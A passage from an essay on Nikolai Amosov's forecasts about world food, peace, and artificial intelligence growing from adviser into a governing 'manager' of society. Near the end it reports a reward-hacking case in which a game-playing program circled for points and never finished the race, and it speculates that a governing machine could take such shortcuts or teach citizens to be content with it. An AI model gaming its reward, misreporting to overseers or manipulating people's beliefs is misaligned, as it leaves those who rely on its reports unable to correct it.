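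He was more pessimistic about food. The 46 poorest countries would have about a billion people and would be short of 100 million tonnes of grain a year. At his minimum of 200 kilograms per person, that is enough grain for 500 million people. Buying it would cost 15 billion dollars a year, almost half the aid that rich countries were then giving. He thought it might take hundreds of millions of deaths to make people economise and make the rich more compassionate.

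Yet he concludes that humanity will most likely survive, and in the afterword he calls the expected losses "tolerable". They may be tolerable for the species, which is the subject of his forecast, but he does not discuss there whether they are tolerable for the people in those 46 countries.

Amosov hoped that wars would no longer play a large part in relations between states, although he thought that poverty and short-sightedness could still drive some peoples to terrorism or war. He relied on the rich countries, and on collective security backed by force, to keep the peace. In 1968 he wrote that modern communications and shrinking cultural differences were drawing humanity together. By 2002 he had added trade, migration, the movement of capital and the internet to these causes, and he saw a "global mind" forming in the United Nations, "so far with a low level of consciousness".

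Amosov did not trust any of this too much. He recalled that at the beginning of the twentieth century people had expected a quiet life and technical marvels, but got world war, revolution and fascism. He was about 50 percent confident that humanity would grow wiser by itself as poor countries developed.

### From adviser to ruler

Amosov sets the mind three great tasks: a happy life for the individual, the best ideology for the state and a future for humanity on Earth. He doubts that natural intelligence can manage them alone, and he looks to science for help. In his view, science could not yet provide it because it had no working model of any living system, "even the most generalised". He reached this harsh verdict even though his own department had spent decades on models of personality and society.

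Amosov proposes linking scientists from different fields through computer networks and giving them artificial intelligence for research. Politicians with scientific training would use artificial intelligence for day-to-day decisions and govern states together with the scientists. Amosov expects realists to dismiss this as "technocratic ravings", but he is encouraged by the international project to decode the human genome, which was then nearly complete. However, the genome researchers had an agreed goal and an agreed way to check whether they had reached it, which people who want to improve society often lack.

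Amosov expected artificial intelligence to develop from a monitor and adviser into something that governs. The Russian word he uses, *upravlyayushchiy*, can also mean a manager, so it need not imply a machine with absolute power. At first the machine would supplement the government. Later it might take over many functions of society's collective mind, providing for citizens' needs and instilling new beliefs in them to soften their natural egoism. He thought this softening was possible to some extent because he had estimated, from 500 experts' answers to a newspaper survey in 1990, that upbringing can change inborn needs by 25 per cent.

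Such a machine, like a government that wants a high happiness score, could simply teach citizens to be content with it. Amosov does not discuss this, but he admits that freedom is difficult to reconcile with the strict control of people that survival may require.

Amosov saw machines as successors to people only in space. Civilisations beyond the Earth "without people" would need an artificial mind that could govern and create. He wondered whether mind might spread through the cosmos and last from one explosion of the universe to the next, which is the unlimited spread in his 1968 table. He did not predict that machines would replace people on Earth, although he said the consequences for "human" civilisation (his quotation marks) were not at all clear.

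Amosov became surer that artificial minds would come and less sure that they would come soon. In 1968 he thought the fourth class might never exist. In 2002 he wrote that an era of technical evolution lay ahead, with models made of electronics, and that artificial intelligence would "undoubtedly" reach the human level, but only after a very long time. The cortex has 100 billion nerve cells, each with thousands of connections, and he said that such figures made him take his hat off to nature. He believed he knew the steps that any mind goes through, from perception and recognition to forecasting, planning and action, and he thought the algorithm of a creative mind was also clear. He conceded that this sounded like a mere declaration, which is fair, because an engineer given only a list of steps would not know how to build any of them.

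AI has advanced faster than Amosov expected in 2002. In July 2025 AI systems from two leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. People also let AI systems write software and carry out tasks on computers, which goes beyond giving advice but is far from governing a state. Amosov's worry about learning has held up better than his assurance that people could regulate it. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly, and it scored higher than human players. If a governing machine learned a similar shortcut, a government that knew its provinces only through the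 machine's reports, as in the grain example, might not notice for years. Some regulation does work. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour on one test almost to zero.
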